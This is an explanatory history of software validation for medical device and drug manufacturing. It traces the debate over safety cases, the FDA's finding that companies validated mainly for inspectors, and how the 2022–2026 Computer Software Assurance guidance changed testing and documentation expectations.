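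Wilkinson's best evidence was a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the safety case rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. Evidence on safety culture was more mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The study reviewed literature on perceived benefits and disadvantages, so it is better evidence of what companies thought they had gained than of how many accidents they had avoided.

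### Safety work that cannot change anyone's mind

The safety researcher Andrew Rae and colleagues coined the term "probative blindness" for safety activity that cannot change beliefs about safety. The idea helps distinguish failing to do the work from another failure that looks similar in the paperwork, in which people do a great deal of work, perhaps conscientiously, but no result they could plausibly get would make them think the system less safe.

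Haddon-Cave's "archaeology" is an example of the second failure. An engineer who spends weeks finding the original design documents for a duct may learn that the manufacturer fitted it as drawn. If the drawing placed a hot duct where fuel could reach it, finding the documents only makes the engineer more confident, whereas asking maintenance crews how often they found fuel in that compartment could have raised doubts.

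If a safety activity finds no problems, that does not show whether it could have detected them, and the same is true of software tests that find no errors. It is more useful to ask the people involved, before they begin, which finding would make them change the design or delay approval.

### What researchers knew by 2020

Nine years after Leveson's paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reported in *Safety Cases* that there was still very little research on whether safety cases were worth the money and effort compared with other safety work. Their criticism carries some weight because all three worked at the University of York, where researchers had developed much of the method. They warned that the field risked "a crisis of legitimacy". Meanwhile, researchers had produced new notations, software tools and mathematical methods for safety cases, and had begun extending them to machine learning.

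The main earlier assessment, from 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. It collected seven claims made for such cases, including that they organise information better than conventional methods and make responsibilities clearer. Habli and colleagues considered these claims too broad to test easily. They described reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes" and said the projects differed too much to compare.

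Better studies would be difficult to run. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers could compare two methods. Serious accidents are also rare, so even a large difference in safety might take many years to appear. The lack of good evidence therefore does not mean that safety cases are ineffective, and most other safety activities have not been shown to work either.

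Habli and colleagues therefore thought it unhelpful to ask whether safety cases have any effect, since they almost certainly do, if only because they use money that could have gone to other safety work and because engineers come to believe in them. The researchers proposed comparing rival explanations of how safety cases change what engineers do, including some in which safety cases do harm, and observing engineers at work to see which fits best.

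They raised the possibility that preparing a safety case by hand helps engineers understand their own system. Researchers often treat this manual work as a weakness that automation should remove. If the benefit comes from doing the work, a company that automates it or pays consultants to do it could end up with an equally good document but engineers who have learned less about the system.

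## 2011 to 2021: Why manufacturers were validating for inspectors

In the 2010s, FDA officials and device manufacturers concluded that companies were writing software validation files mainly to satisfy inspectors, and that this left too little time for testing. Uzzaman had reached much the same view of the drug industry in 2003. The officials and manufacturers had weaker evidence than Haddon-Cave had. They relied mostly on interviews, meetings and companies' accounts of their own projects, and many of the people involved wanted cheaper validation or had software to sell.

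### From the Case for Quality to a joint team

The diagnosis began with a broader FDA inquiry into device quality, *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality*, published in October 2011. The agency interviewed quality experts and device companies, and searched its databases of recalls and adverse events (deaths, injuries or malfunctions that may involve a device). *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality* (Newberger, 2011) reports that, according to interviewees, companies often had to put compliance ahead of quality because a compliance failure was more likely to bring a warning letter or a Form 483, on which inspectors list objectionable conditions. Interviewees also said that inspectors and district offices applied the rules inconsistently, and that some companies had a reason not to make a device safer, since the FDA might respond by requiring a recall of the existing version.

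The statistics in the report were weaker than the interviews. The FDA found that reports of serious adverse events had outpaced the industry's growth by 8% a year since 2001. This figure did not adjust for the number of devices in use, as Newberger objected, so it could not show that devices were getting worse.

The agency launched its Case for Quality programme the same year. It wanted manufacturers to treat compliance as "the baseline", in the words of the FDA's *Case for Quality*, and to adopt practices that made better products. Steven Silverman, who ran the device centre's compliance office, thought his job title reflected the old attitude. "I am the head of the office of compliance, not the office of quality," he told an industry panel, according to the trade magazine MPO.

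Silverman (2014) told manufacturers in *Update on FDA Medical Device Quality Initiatives* that inspectors kept finding the same problems every year. The number of inspections with the most serious outcome rose from 157 in 2008 to 260 in 2013, partly because the FDA increased its routine device inspections from 1,533 to 2,201 over the same years.

Software validation became a specific target in 2015, when Siemens, which sells factory software to device makers, held a roundtable for device executives. The executives named computer system validation (CSV) as a major barrier to getting value from new technology, according to BioPharm International (2022), which reported on the roundtable. Common complaints were that validation took too long, that auditors expected huge amounts of documentation, and that companies struggled to manage errors in their test scripts, the written instructions that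 testers follow.

An FDA pilot program began in March 2016, and the device maker Zoll Medical took part. Medtech Insight's *US FDA Pilot Program Speeds Off-The-Shelf Software Validation* called the program "little-noted" and reported that companies might save time by relying on a software supplier's own validation for low-risk functions.

By 2019 the FDA and industry had a joint team with 23 listed members, including three from Siemens and others from Medtronic, Boston Scientific and Johnson & Johnson. Siemens was open about its interest. Sampson wrote in *Introduction*, a post on the Siemens blog, that the company had approached industry and the FDA in the hope of serving its customers better. Siemens stood to sell more software if validation became easier, though that doesn't make the complaints false.

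The team took its case to FDA leaders in November 2019. Industry–FDA CSV Team's *Removing Barriers To Technology Adoption* (2019) attributed much of the burden to "Fear of a 483", which companies had learned from past FDA investigations and from consultants. It also quoted complaints from industry, without naming the speakers:

- "We are risk-based… everything is high risk!"
- "We validate all Software… like product Software!"
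- "It took 4x longer for CSV than the actual analysis!"

In an earlier presentation, *FDA and Industry Collaboration on Computer Software Assurance (CSA)*, Moussally, Spiegler and colleagues (2019) put the main complaint more plainly: companies were "doing things for the auditor".

### How inspections shaped the testing

Inspectors mostly read files. They can find a missing signature in minutes, and the company can hardly dispute it. To show that a test was too easy, an inspector has to understand the software, work out which faults matter and argue that the test would have missed them. Companies therefore have more reason to worry about missing paperwork than about weak tests. The joint team did not prove this by comparing inspections, but it fits what companies told the FDA in 2011 and the complaints about paperwork in the warning letters of 2003 and 2004.

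A quality manager who doesn't know which inspector will come has to prepare for the strictest one. Unnecessary documents cost money but rarely lead to a citation, while the manager may have to defend leaving a document out. The easiest solution is to write one procedure and apply it to everything. The law firm King & Spalding described the result, with companies planning the same activities and documents whatever the software's size, complexity or risk.

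*Does CSA Mean "Complete Stupidity Assured?"* (McDowall, 2021) describes an organisation that used a laboratory instrument, an ultraviolet spectrometer, to measure how much light samples absorbed at only one or two wavelengths. Its procedure still required a user requirements specification, a functional specification, a design specification and a detailed risk assessment, followed by detailed test instructions and screenshots to show that the tester had carried out every step.

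The screenshots make sense if the main reader is an inspector. They help convince someone who was not there that the tester reached each screen, but they seldom help the tester find faults. McDowall would keep them for cases such as a message that appears briefly and leaves no other record. He also criticised companies for giving trained staff instructions fit for someone "off the street", and for making them record, date and initial the result of each step.

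McDowall audited one test script that ran from November to February because the testers were waiting for a password to expire after 90 days. He argued that they were only checking whether a computer can count. That goes a little too far, because a program can count the days correctly and still accept an expired password. His stronger argument was that users would easily notice the failure, and that a password that lasted 91 days would do little to endanger a product. Ruling out such a minor fault did not justify three months of waiting.

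McDowall's last example shows paperwork delaying a fix. An auditor found that everyone in a laboratory shared one user account, so nobody could tell who had done what, and rated the problem critical. The laboratory then carried out a formal risk assessment, which gave the problem a numerical score and the same rating, before it gave each person an account.

Long scripts also cause problems because they contain mistakes. Suppose a script tells the tester to press "Save", but the supplier has renamed the button "Submit". The software works, yet the tester has to record a deviation, and someone else has to investigate it and approve a correction. In a 2020 presentation from ISPE, the society that publishes GAMP, one company reported "numerous deviations related to documentation and testing errors" under its old approach. The joint team also collected a complaint that most deviations were documentation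 errors, not software bugs.

Boston Scientific reported that it wrote 1,196 test cases for its existing calibration system and rehearsed them in two dry runs. It corrected more than 200 errors in the test protocol, about one for every six test cases. After one formal run, it had found no defects in the software.

The software may have been sound. But the company tested every feature the same way, so it may have spent too little effort on the features most likely to fail. An inspector reading only the formal results would see a clean pass in either case. The dry runs had revealed nothing about the software, but they had removed most of the mistakes that would have made the record look untidy.

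The cost of validation also affected companies' choice of software. The joint team reported that manufacturers were slow to install security patches because each change meant more validation. One company rejected an inexpensive data analysis tool because validating it would cost too much. A factory can therefore keep using an old program that has excellent validation files but known security holes, instead of a safer, newer program that it has not validated.

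### Where the "80%" figures came from

The best-known figure from this period is that companies spent 80% of their validation time on documents and only 20% on testing. It goes back at least to April 2019, when Moussally and colleagues showed it in a chart at a validation conference. They gave no data or source. They used the same 80/20 split to describe how much companies focused on documentation versus testing when assessing risk, which suggests that the numbers were illustrative.

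In November 2019 the joint team put the chart under the heading "Channelling John Murray". Murray was an FDA official who had served on the team, so the figure may have started as his rule of thumb. Francisco Vicenty, who managed the Case for Quality at the FDA, had described the same imbalance in a 2018 webinar. According to Greenlight Guru's *FDA Case for Quality* (2019), he said that the "vast majority" of companies' focus went to documentation or compliance, without giving a percentage. There is no sign that anyone measured how companies across the industry divided their time.

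A second figure is that 80% of test problems came from mistakes by testers or in test instructions. McDowall repeated it in 2021 as one of the reasons the FDA had identified validation as a problem, but gave no source. It probably comes from Vericel, whose experience Moussally and colleagues presented in 2019. When Vericel validated a production scheduling system, "80% issues were test script issues". This may well be a real count, but it covers one project at one company, and the slide doesn't give the number of issues.

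Even an accurate figure of 80% would not show that the testing was weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of scripts contains 40 mistakes and the software contains 10 faults. If the testers find everything, script mistakes make up 80% of the recorded problems. The share would be the same if the software contained 40 faults and the testers found all the script mistakes but only a quarter of the faults. The percentage does show that people spend time on problems unrelated to the software.

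Other figures from the pilots mostly concern cost:

- Gilead Sciences looked back at six systems and estimated that the new approach would have saved 36% of the validation effort, or $423,000.
- Matlis, in *Stop Validating Computer Systems to Death!*, reproduced an FDA presentation from May 2018 in which a test script took 14 hours under the usual approach and two hours under a lighter one.
- The same presentation estimated that a company with $10 billion in revenue and 100 systems could save $1.62 million a year. This is exactly what 1,500 scripts would save at $90 an hour, a rate used elsewhere in the presentation, so it looks like a projection and not a measured saving.

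ICU Medical, another device company, reported that its old approach had found 50% fewer system issues than its new one. This is more relevant than any of the savings because it suggests that heavy scripting had left faults undiscovered. But the company's slide did not include the number of issues or show whether the systems compared were similar. The evidence that validation missed faults is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it was slow and expensive, which is fairly good.

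### How often inspectors cited software validation

The FDA's inspection data help show how justified the fear of a Form 483 was. In 2014, inspectors cited paragraph 820.70(i), the software validation rule, 32 times in 2,213 inspections. In fiscal year 2017, according to the FDA, they cited it 45 times in 2,235 inspections. Even if every citation came from a different inspection, inspectors cited the rule in only about 2% of inspections.

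Warning letters were rarer still. The FDA sent 33 letters about quality system violations in the 2017 financial year, down from 172 in 2013. It listed the production rules that those 33 letters cited most often, with separate lists for US and foreign companies. Neither list included the software paragraph, even though the lists included rules cited only once or twice.

These figures suggest that companies overestimated the danger, but they don't prove it. Citations may have been rare because companies kept thorough files. A quality manager may also dread days of questioning even when it leads to no citation. And the totals combine companies that had failed to test their software with companies that had tested it but lacked the paperwork.

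Some companies that adopted lighter validation passed their audits. The joint team's examples included a successful audit of software validation by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). One industry member reported that a European auditor liked their company's risk-based approach and said other companies argued with him about it. But the team was trying to persuade people to change, so it had little reason to publicise audits that went badly.

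### Whether the FDA or the companies were to blame

The admission often credited to Vicenty, that the FDA had caused the problem, is an interviewer's summary and not a direct quotation. *An Interview with Francisco (Cisco) Vicenty* (Matlis, February 2018) states that validation had become a barrier to new technology "primarily due to a lack of clarity on the agency's part". Siemens hosted the accompanying webinar. But *At 21, Computer System Validation Comes of Age* (Matlis, 2018) repeated the statement that July, and it fits with Vicenty's other remarks that year. In the webinar with Greenlight Guru, which sells quality management software, he called the cost of validation "an eye-opener for us at the FDA" because he had learned that validating a system often cost up to twice as much as the system itself.

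Vicenty also blamed the industry. Matlis quotes him warning that its emphasis on meeting regulatory requirements "has the potential to increase risk to patients".

The official version was much milder when the FDA presented its draft guidance in October 2022. Vicenty said that manufacturers had "expressed desire for greater clarity" about what the agency expected, whereas in 2018 the lack of clarity had been described as the FDA's failing. His prepared remarks did not mention fear of inspectors or the 80% figures. One industry comment on the draft, quoted by RAPS, still bluntly described past approaches to validation as "historically rigid and non-value added".

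McDowall, a consultant with more than 35 years of validation experience, thought companies already had all the freedom they needed. The FDA's 2002 guidance told them to match their effort to the risk. European rules for drug manufacturers also based the extent of validation on a documented risk assessment, and let companies combine the installation and operational qualification documents. Since 2008, GAMP had explained how to use a supplier's testing. For the simple spectrometer, McDowall would have put the requirements, tests, results and release decision into one fairly short document.

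Vicenty agreed about the rules, at least for devices. He told the Greenlight Guru webinar that "there is nothing in the regulations preventing you" from basing validation on risk. The two men disagreed about whether companies needed new guidance to use this freedom. Novak (2026), in *What Is Computer Software Assurance, And What Are Its Benefits?*, supports Vicenty's view that they did. Most organisations had not adopted the risk-based approach in the 2002 guidance, probably because they were unsure which documents they needed and worried about compliance. A clearer statement from the FDA could therefore help even if it changed no rule, but only if companies believed that inspectors would accept the results.

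McDowall's complaint about the FDA's conduct is harder to answer. The agency had promised draft guidance since 2018 but had published none by September 2021. Meanwhile, officials and companies were promoting the new approach at conferences, which McDowall called "regulation by presentation and publication". A manufacturer cannot safely cite a conference presentation to an inspector as its reason for writing less documentation.

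His own article illustrates the danger. He understood the new approach to allow "undocumented testing" and warned drug laboratories against it. Yet Moussally and colleagues had asked for a record of even the most informal test, including who did it and what they found. Vicenty's team later had to explain that "unscripted testing does not mean undocumented". If an expert who followed the subject closely could misunderstand the approach, companies probably did too.

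### A UK inspector's case of missing evidence

Naeem (2017), in *Computer System Validation*, describes a case in which missing records were more than a technicality. Naeem inspected clinical trials for the MHRA, and the organisation he visited had released a major upgrade to software for use in trials. It described a robust testing process to the inspectors. Its developers tested the source code, and then independent colleagues followed formal scripts to test the finished program as a user would.

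The organisation could provide only draft specifications, so the inspectors could not establish what the finished software was supposed to do. They chose four functions labelled "Business Critical" in the drafts and asked for evidence that someone had developed and tested them. The organisation found a test script for only one of the four, and that test had failed. It had no record that anyone had fixed the fault, repeated the test or removed the function.

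The organisation had a validation report but could not produce the versions of the specification that the report referred to. The report might have satisfied an inspector who checked only that it existed.

The inspectors issued a critical finding. Software of this kind may check for errors in trial data or stop researchers from enrolling ineligible patients, and nobody could show that these safeguards worked. The organisation's handling of a bug fix was also worrying, because a developer made further changes after the first round of testing. The final tests used scripts approved before those changes, so they may not have covered the new code.

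Naeem did not establish that the software had harmed a patient or corrupted a trial, and he acknowledged that the organisation might have done the missing tests but failed to keep the records. He wrote that an inspector has to draw the same conclusion from poor testing and poor documentation, because neither leaves enough evidence that the system is fit for use. This policy also leads cautious companies to screenshot every step. The inspectors had picked four important functions and asked what happened when someone tested them. They had not asked for screenshots, and a short record of each test and its result could have answered the question.

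## 2022 to 2026: What Computer Software Assurance changed

In September 2021, McDowall was still waiting for the FDA's guidance. The FDA published a draft on 13 September 2022 and a final version on 24 September 2025, which it replaced with a revised version on 3 February 2026, the day after its new quality regulation took effect. All three versions describe Computer Software Assurance (CSA), a risk-based approach to building and keeping confidence that software is fit for its intended use. The FDA wants the burden of validation to be "no more than necessary to address the risk".

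The FDA made most of its revisions between the draft and the 2025 version. It added a section of definitions, updated its examples of testing and applied the approach to more types of software. ISPE (2022) had welcomed the draft's focus on fitness for intended use. The FDA did not accept every change that commenters requested. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the agency had not brought the text closer to ICH Q9, a guideline on quality risk management.

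The 2026 revision mainly replaced references to the old regulation with ones to ISO 13485, but one of these changes has some substance. In 2025 the FDA only recommended that manufacturers use a risk analysis to choose their validation work. In 2026 it pointed out that ISO 13485, which the regulation now incorporates, requires validation to be proportionate to risk. A company that validates every program in the same way can therefore no longer defend this simply as caution, although an inspector probably wouldn't cite it for testing too much.

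At the FDA's webinar in October 2022, Vicenty described the approach as four steps. A manufacturer identifies the software's intended use, works out the risk if the software fails, chooses assurance activities to match that risk, and keeps a sufficient record. Assurance activities include tests and other checks, such as assessing a supplier.

### Identifying what each function is for

A manufacturer first decides whether the software is part of production or the quality system. This includes software that is directly involved, such as a program that inspects products or keeps quality records, and software that only supports the work, such as a tool for testing the programs that run the factory. Both kinds need validation, but supporting software usually needs less. In one of the FDA's examples, a rented cloud storage service needs validation if it holds required quality records, but not if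 it holds production data outside those records.

The manufacturer then looks separately at the software's features, functions and operations. In the FDA's terms, features combine into functions, and functions combine into operations. The 2002 guidance had already let manufacturers ignore functions they did not use. CSA also encourages them to vary how much work they do on each function they use.

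For example, the FDA describes a manufacturer that buys a program for managing nonconformances. One function opens a record when staff find a bad part. If it fails, the paperwork may be late, but staff will still separate and label the affected products. Another function prompts the user to decide whether to correct or remove bad products that have already left the manufacturer's control. If that prompt never appears, dangerous products could stay in use. The manufacturer therefore tests the second function much more thoroughly than the first, even though both are in the same program.

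Vicenty told the FDA's webinar audience that a company using Word or Excel as sold had little more to do. But a company that built a spreadsheet to do calculations for a quality record would be validating "that specific sheet, that application, not Excel".

### Deciding whether a failure could compromise safety

A function poses a high process risk if its failure may cause "a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety". Every other function is "not high process risk", including one whose failure may cause a quality problem that would not foreseeably make the device less safe. Manufacturers may use finer grades, such as intermediate or low, but the FDA gives the same general advice for everything below high.

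The failure has to be reasonably foreseeable, but it doesn't have to be likely. A power cut may be unlikely on any given day, but a manufacturer can foresee that one could happen at some point in the system's life. In the draft, the FDA explained that nobody could estimate the likelihood of these software failures from historical data or modelling. It later dropped this explanation but kept the rule. The rule makes it harder for a company to dismiss a dangerous failure by giving it a low probability that nobody can check.

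High process risk functions generally include those that:

- keep temperature, pressure or other conditions at levels essential to device safety
- accept or reject products with little or no human review
- adjust a process automatically
- produce instructions that patients need to use a device safely
- track data essential to device safety and quality

Functions that only record process data for later review, or route complaints to the right person, are generally not high process risk.

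The FDA revised these lists in 2025. The draft's first example of high process risk covered conditions essential to "device safety or quality". The final version removed "or quality", which brought the example closer to the definition. The draft's lower-risk list included software that provides alerts "when an exception occurs in an established process". Read literally, this could have covered the alarm on a curing oven, even if nothing else stopped spoiled products from reaching patients. The FDA narrowed the entry to alerts "relevant to managing data".

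Two examples about ordering stock show how the rating can change. In the first, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. A software failure could send the wrong material, which would be a quality problem. But the person should reject it, so the failure should not foreseeably compromise safety. The manufacturer rates the function as an intermediate process risk, which counts as not high.

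In the second factory, similar software orders, delivers and checks the materials, and no qualified person looks at them before they are used. The wrong material could go straight into a device, so the manufacturer rates the function as a high process risk. It must base its assurance work on how badly the device could hurt someone, but it can count work it has already done on its barcode scanners and material data.

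Both factories could use identical ordering and delivery software. If the first factory later automated the check, its ordering function would become a high process risk even if its code stayed the same. A manufacturer therefore needs to revisit its risk ratings when it changes either its software or how people work.

The lower rating also depends on how reliably the person catches the software's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software sends the wrong material once in 1,000 deliveries. If the person catches 99% of these mistakes, one delivery in 100,000 puts the wrong material into production. If two materials look alike and the person catches only half, the figure is one in 2,000. The FDA's example does not include any test of how well the person catches these mistakes.

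Ratings also affect how soon the FDA learns of software changes. For devices that needed premarket approval, a manufacturer should generally send a 30-day notice of a software change that could foreseeably compromise safety. It may be able to leave other changes for its annual report. A company therefore has reason to prefer a lower rating, which lets it do less validation and may let it report changes later.

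### Choosing how to test

In scripted testing, someone records the test cases, and then a person or an automated tool runs them. In unscripted testing, written instructions do not prescribe what the tester does. The FDA describes three kinds of unscripted testing:

- **Scenario testing:** the tester tries sequences of interactions between the software and other systems, including its users.
- **Error guessing:** the tester uses knowledge of past failures to guess where the software might fail.
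- **Exploratory testing:** the tester designs and runs tests spontaneously, drawing on experience and on what earlier tests revealed.

A tester following a script might heat the curing oven to 180 degrees and confirm that the alarm sounds. A tester using error guessing might remember that an older controller lost its settings in a power cut, and unplug the oven. An exploratory tester might notice that the screen freezes briefly when two ovens report at once, and then try five. The scripted test is easier to repeat after each software change, but the other two testers may find faults that nobody thought to write a test for.

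The FDA suggests considering scripted testing, or a mix of scripted and unscripted testing, for high process risk functions, and unscripted testing for the rest. In 2025 it added that this division is not strict, since unscripted testing may suit some high process risk functions better, and an automated script may be the most efficient way to test a lower-risk one. The correction was useful because companies could have read the draft as treating a script as proof of rigour.

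The FDA also changed how it described the least formal kind of testing. The draft called it "ad-hoc testing" and defined it mainly as testing that does not rely on large amounts of documentation. The final version calls it "scenario testing" and defines it by what the tester does.

The table shows what the FDA suggests writing for each type. Robust scripted testing is the most detailed. Limited scripted testing uses scripts for some functions and unscripted testing for others.

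| Type of testing | Written before the test | Description of the test in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Robust scripted | Objectives, step-by-step test cases and expected results | Detailed report, with a result for each test case |
| Limited scripted | A limited set of step-by-step cases with expected results, and a note of the unscripted testing | Summary, with a result for each test case |
| Scenario | No test plan | Summary of the features and functions tested |
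| Error guessing | No test plan | Summary of the failure modes tested |
| Exploratory | Objectives with pass/fail criteria, but no steps | Summary of the objectives tested |

All five records should also include the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, any issues found, a conclusion about whether the software is acceptable, the tester's name and the date. Someone other than the tester should approve the record when appropriate. The draft listed independent approval for both kinds of scripted test without qualification, but the final version calls for independent approval of test plans only "when appropriate".

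The FDA tightened its advice on exploratory testing. The draft guidance asked only for objectives in the plan, but since 2025 the FDA has also suggested setting pass/fail criteria for each objective. This makes it harder for a tester to decide after seeing a result that it was good enough.

Scenario testing and error guessing have no such safeguard. If the tester finds nothing wrong, the test description may be a few lines saying what the tester tried and that no issues arose. A company that ran no test could write the same lines. It could also invent the results of a scripted test, but it would have to make up many more details, which an inspector could compare with other records.

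A participant in an FDA webinar raised a legal version of this problem. The regulation then required validation "according to an established protocol", and he asked how a test without an approved protocol could satisfy it. Vicenty replied that manufacturers had a lot of flexibility about what counted as a protocol, and that testers would still set out some objectives. This answer works for exploratory testing, but less well for the two types of testing that the FDA lists as having no test plan.

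### The spreadsheet example and the older kind of file

The FDA's sample record for a nonconformance spreadsheet, in which a tester types text into a number field, shows all four steps. The spreadsheet's intended use is monitoring. The manufacturer decides that it does not pose a high process risk, because other controls and inspections stop bad products from leaving the factory. The manufacturer therefore chooses exploratory testing, which Jane Smith carries out on 9 July 2025.

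Four of her five objectives pass at the first attempt, and one, updating data, fails. The last objective, checking that the calculated fields update correctly, passes, but she notes the text error under it as a deviation.

The manufacturer adds a rule that allows only numbers, and the updated spreadsheet passes a retest. Smith concludes in the record that the spreadsheet is acceptable, since anyone who entered text by mistake would see the error immediately and the error would not affect the intended use.

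In the 2022 draft, the FDA recorded that the manufacturer had added the rule, but not that anyone had tested the spreadsheet afterwards. The FDA later added the retest, which was important because its recall figures had shown how often changes introduce new defects. The record still has a small gap, as it does not make clear whether "Version 1.2" is the spreadsheet before or after the new rule.

The older practice would probably have produced a much longer file. GMP Publishing's *What elements should be contained in a validation plan for Excel spreadsheets* gives a conventional list, from user requirements to a final report. The middle column below is reconstructed from that list and the habits described earlier, so a real company's file might differ.

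| Subject | A file under the older practice | The FDA's example record |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A user requirements specification | One sentence on the intended use, and one on why it counts as quality system software |
| Risk | A separate risk assessment | A paragraph explaining why the risk is not high |
| Design | Documentation of how someone built the spreadsheet | Its name and version number |
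| Test plan | Approved step-by-step scripts with expected results | One goal and five objectives |
| Test evidence | A result, initials and often a screenshot for each step | One result for each objective |
| The text error | A deviation form, an investigation and an approved correction | A description of the error, the fix and the retest |
| Conclusion | A summary report with several signatures | A short paragraph, one name and one date |

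For a spreadsheet that only draws graphs, most of the extra documents would add little. A scripted test with only valid numbers would have missed the text error unless the tester made the same slip. But Smith's test was not especially demanding either, since she typed the text by accident. The FDA had advised in 2002 that testers should deliberately try invalid inputs.

The short record would be much less adequate for a spreadsheet whose calculations affect decisions. Rx-360's *FDA ORA Spreadsheet Validation* (2018) lists faults in laboratory spreadsheets, including a line-fitting formula with the x and y axes swapped. Suppose samples containing 1, 2 and 3 milligrams per millilitre (mg/mL) give instrument readings of 10, 20 and 30. The correct slope is 10, so a reading of 20 means 20/10, or 2 mg/mL. With the axes swapped, the slope becomes 0.1 and the same reading gives 20/0.1, or 200 mg/mL.

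Anyone would notice an error that large, but a slope close to 1 would produce a much smaller error. The calculated fields would still update when someone changed the data, so watching them update would not reveal the fault. A tester would need to enter data with a known answer and check that the result matches it.

Rx-360 also describes spreadsheets in which analysts could freely change the formulas, and manual checks that used different formulas from the spreadsheet. The design documents in an older file could help here, because a reviewer could use them to check which formulas should be in the spreadsheet. The older practice also had lighter options. Under the Swiss AGIT guideline on spreadsheets in laboratory studies, a calculation sheet used only once needs just a quality check, in which someone repeats the calculation with a calculator. AGIT recommends full validation for sheets of that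 kind that the laboratory uses routinely.

### Why the FDA prefers system logs to screenshots

The FDA recommends that manufacturers use the software's own system logs, audit trails and other data as evidence, rather than paper documents, screenshots or copies of results that the software already stores.

A screenshot shows one moment that the tester chose to capture, and the tester has to stop to take it. A log can record each action automatically, with the user and the time, including failed attempts that the tester might have left out. Logs can therefore partly make up for short test records. If a tester wrote only three lines, an inspector could use the log to confirm that the tester used the software that day and see what they tried. This works only if the software keeps a detailed log and the tester cannot edit it.

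However, the log usually comes from the system under test, so a fault in the system may also affect the log. An oven controller might record "alarm on" when it sends the signal, even if the siren is broken. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider whether digital records are accurate, reliable and authentic. In its example of a system for managing staff training, the testers try to delete the audit trail.

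Part 11, the FDA's regulation on electronic records, generally applies to an electronic log if the company needs it as evidence of validation, but not to routine activity logs that it doesn't need for this purpose.

### What stayed the same

Device makers still have to validate production and quality system software for its intended use and keep records that prove it. The guidance replaced only Section 6 of the 2002 document. When a participant in the FDA's webinar asked what would happen to requirements and functional specifications, Vicenty said the advice in the older guidance was still valid.

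The guidance also does not bind manufacturers or the FDA. A manufacturer can meet the regulation in some other way, and following the guidance gives a company no legal protection.

Another participant asked whether a company could receive a Form 483 for underestimating a risk. Vicenty answered that the FDA enforces the regulation, so any observation would concern a possible violation of it. He added that manufacturers are the experts on their own processes, and that the approach lets them discuss with an inspector why they chose a rating. This might not reassure a quality manager who was afraid of inspectors, since it could mean defending a judgement in person instead of handing over a thick file. The FDA said it would train its inspectors after finalising the guidance.

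The guidance still covers only software used in device production and quality systems, though since 2025 the FDA has said that this includes artificial intelligence tools used for those purposes. Two webinar participants asked whether the guidance would apply to drug manufacturing, and officials replied that it addressed the device rule. Vicenty thought the drug side had its own guidance and standards built on similar principles.

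### Less paper, but not always more testing

The FDA's examples only partly support summing up CSA as "less paper, more testing". These examples, in an appendix to the 2026 guidance, apply the approach to 11 groups of functions in four imaginary systems.

| What the manufacturer does after assessing the supplier and setting up the software | Groups of functions |
|---|---|
| Detailed scripted testing, with repeated runs | 2 |
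| Unscripted testing only | 6 |
| An automated script for some functions and exploratory testing for others | 1 |
| No further testing | 2 |

Only the two groups with detailed scripts are rated as high process risk. Their records are still fairly heavy, with a test protocol, a detailed report, a result for every test case and an authorised signature. The paperwork shrinks mainly for lower-risk functions, and the guidance does not require companies to spend the time saved on other testing.

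Both groups of functions that receive no further testing are in a program for analysing business data. One is the help menu, which few people would want to test. The other produces statistics, graphs and reports from several databases. The supplier has validated these functions, and the manufacturer has assessed the system's capability, evaluated the supplier and installed the program. The manufacturer's record lists the intended use, the risk analysis, the conclusion, the assessor's name and the date. It includes no test by the manufacturer, so here the company does less testing as well as less paperwork.

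This may be reasonable, because a supplier knows its own code and its tests may be better than any a customer could do. Repeating them would waste time. But the FDA also accepts more indirect evidence. When a manufacturer can't audit a supplier, the FDA suggests alternatives such as ISO certificates, reports on the supplier's controls, and documents about how the supplier develops and secures its software. It writes that for some lower-risk functions, such work "may be all the assurance that is needed". When asked at the webinar whether there was a minimum amount of assurance work, Vicenty said the FDA had not set one.

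In 1983, the FDA told drug inspectors that a vendor's certificate was not enough by itself. Certificates are still paperwork, and many describe how a supplier works rather than whether a particular function does its job. Reviewing them can uncover problems such as an expired certificate or a supplier with no system for tracking bugs, but it cannot reveal that a report omits some complaints because two of the manufacturer's databases spell a product's name differently. To find that error, someone would have to run the report on the manufacturer's data and count the complaints.

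In the FDA's example of a cloud service, the manufacturer makes better use of supplier documents. For each automatic update, the supplier sends a summary of the changes, the tests and their results. The manufacturer works out from this summary how the update could affect its own use of the service, then chooses and runs tests suited to that risk.

CSA also creates some paperwork. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* advises manufacturers to list all their software, match it to its intended uses, rate each function's process risk and "Document everything—digitally and efficiently". The law firm sells help with this work, so it has an interest in making the task sound large, but a company does need to record why it chose a light approach.

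Those ratings deserve at least as much scrutiny as the test records, because they determine how much the manufacturer tests. The FDA's data analysis example shows how sensitive they can be to wording. The FDA rates the functions that connect the program to its databases as a high process risk, because bad data could distort the analysis and hide a safety problem. It gives the functions that perform the analysis a lower rating, although a mistake in the statistics could hide the same problem. It justifies the lower rating by saying that the reports are for monitoring and that the software "is not intended to inform quality decisions". Yet the manufacturer bought the program to understand how its products perform and find ways to improve them. If managers start using the graphs to decide which problems to investigate, the written intended use will be wrong, and the manufacturer will be relying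 on statistics it has never tested.

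## 2022 to 2026: Whether practice followed the new guidance

In September 2022, the month the FDA published its draft guidance, the consultancy KPMG and the conference and training network KENX surveyed 163 people who worked on software validation or knew about it. KPMG's *Shifting from compliance to quality* (2022) reports that 25% said their organisation already had a "robust" CSA programme and 37% said it had one in progress for the next three years. Another 10% reported no plans, 5% had not heard of the planned guidance, and 23% did not answer.

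Those who claimed a robust programme almost certainly did not build it on the draft, which was at most a few weeks old. They may have meant the risk-based validation that officials had promoted at conferences since 2018. In the same survey, 72% said their validation policy already allowed a risk-based approach, but KPMG had gathered from talking to companies that many were not fully using one. KPMG sells advice on adopting CSA, and the people it reached through a training network were probably more enthusiastic about it than most.

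The survey also gives some idea of validation costs before the change. KPMG's summary puts validation at "typically at least 40 to 50 percent" of a programme's cost, but half of the respondents put it below 25% of project spending, and only 12% put it above 50%. About 46% used no automated tools for validation testing, so many companies were poorly prepared to follow the FDA's recommendation to replace screenshots with digital records.

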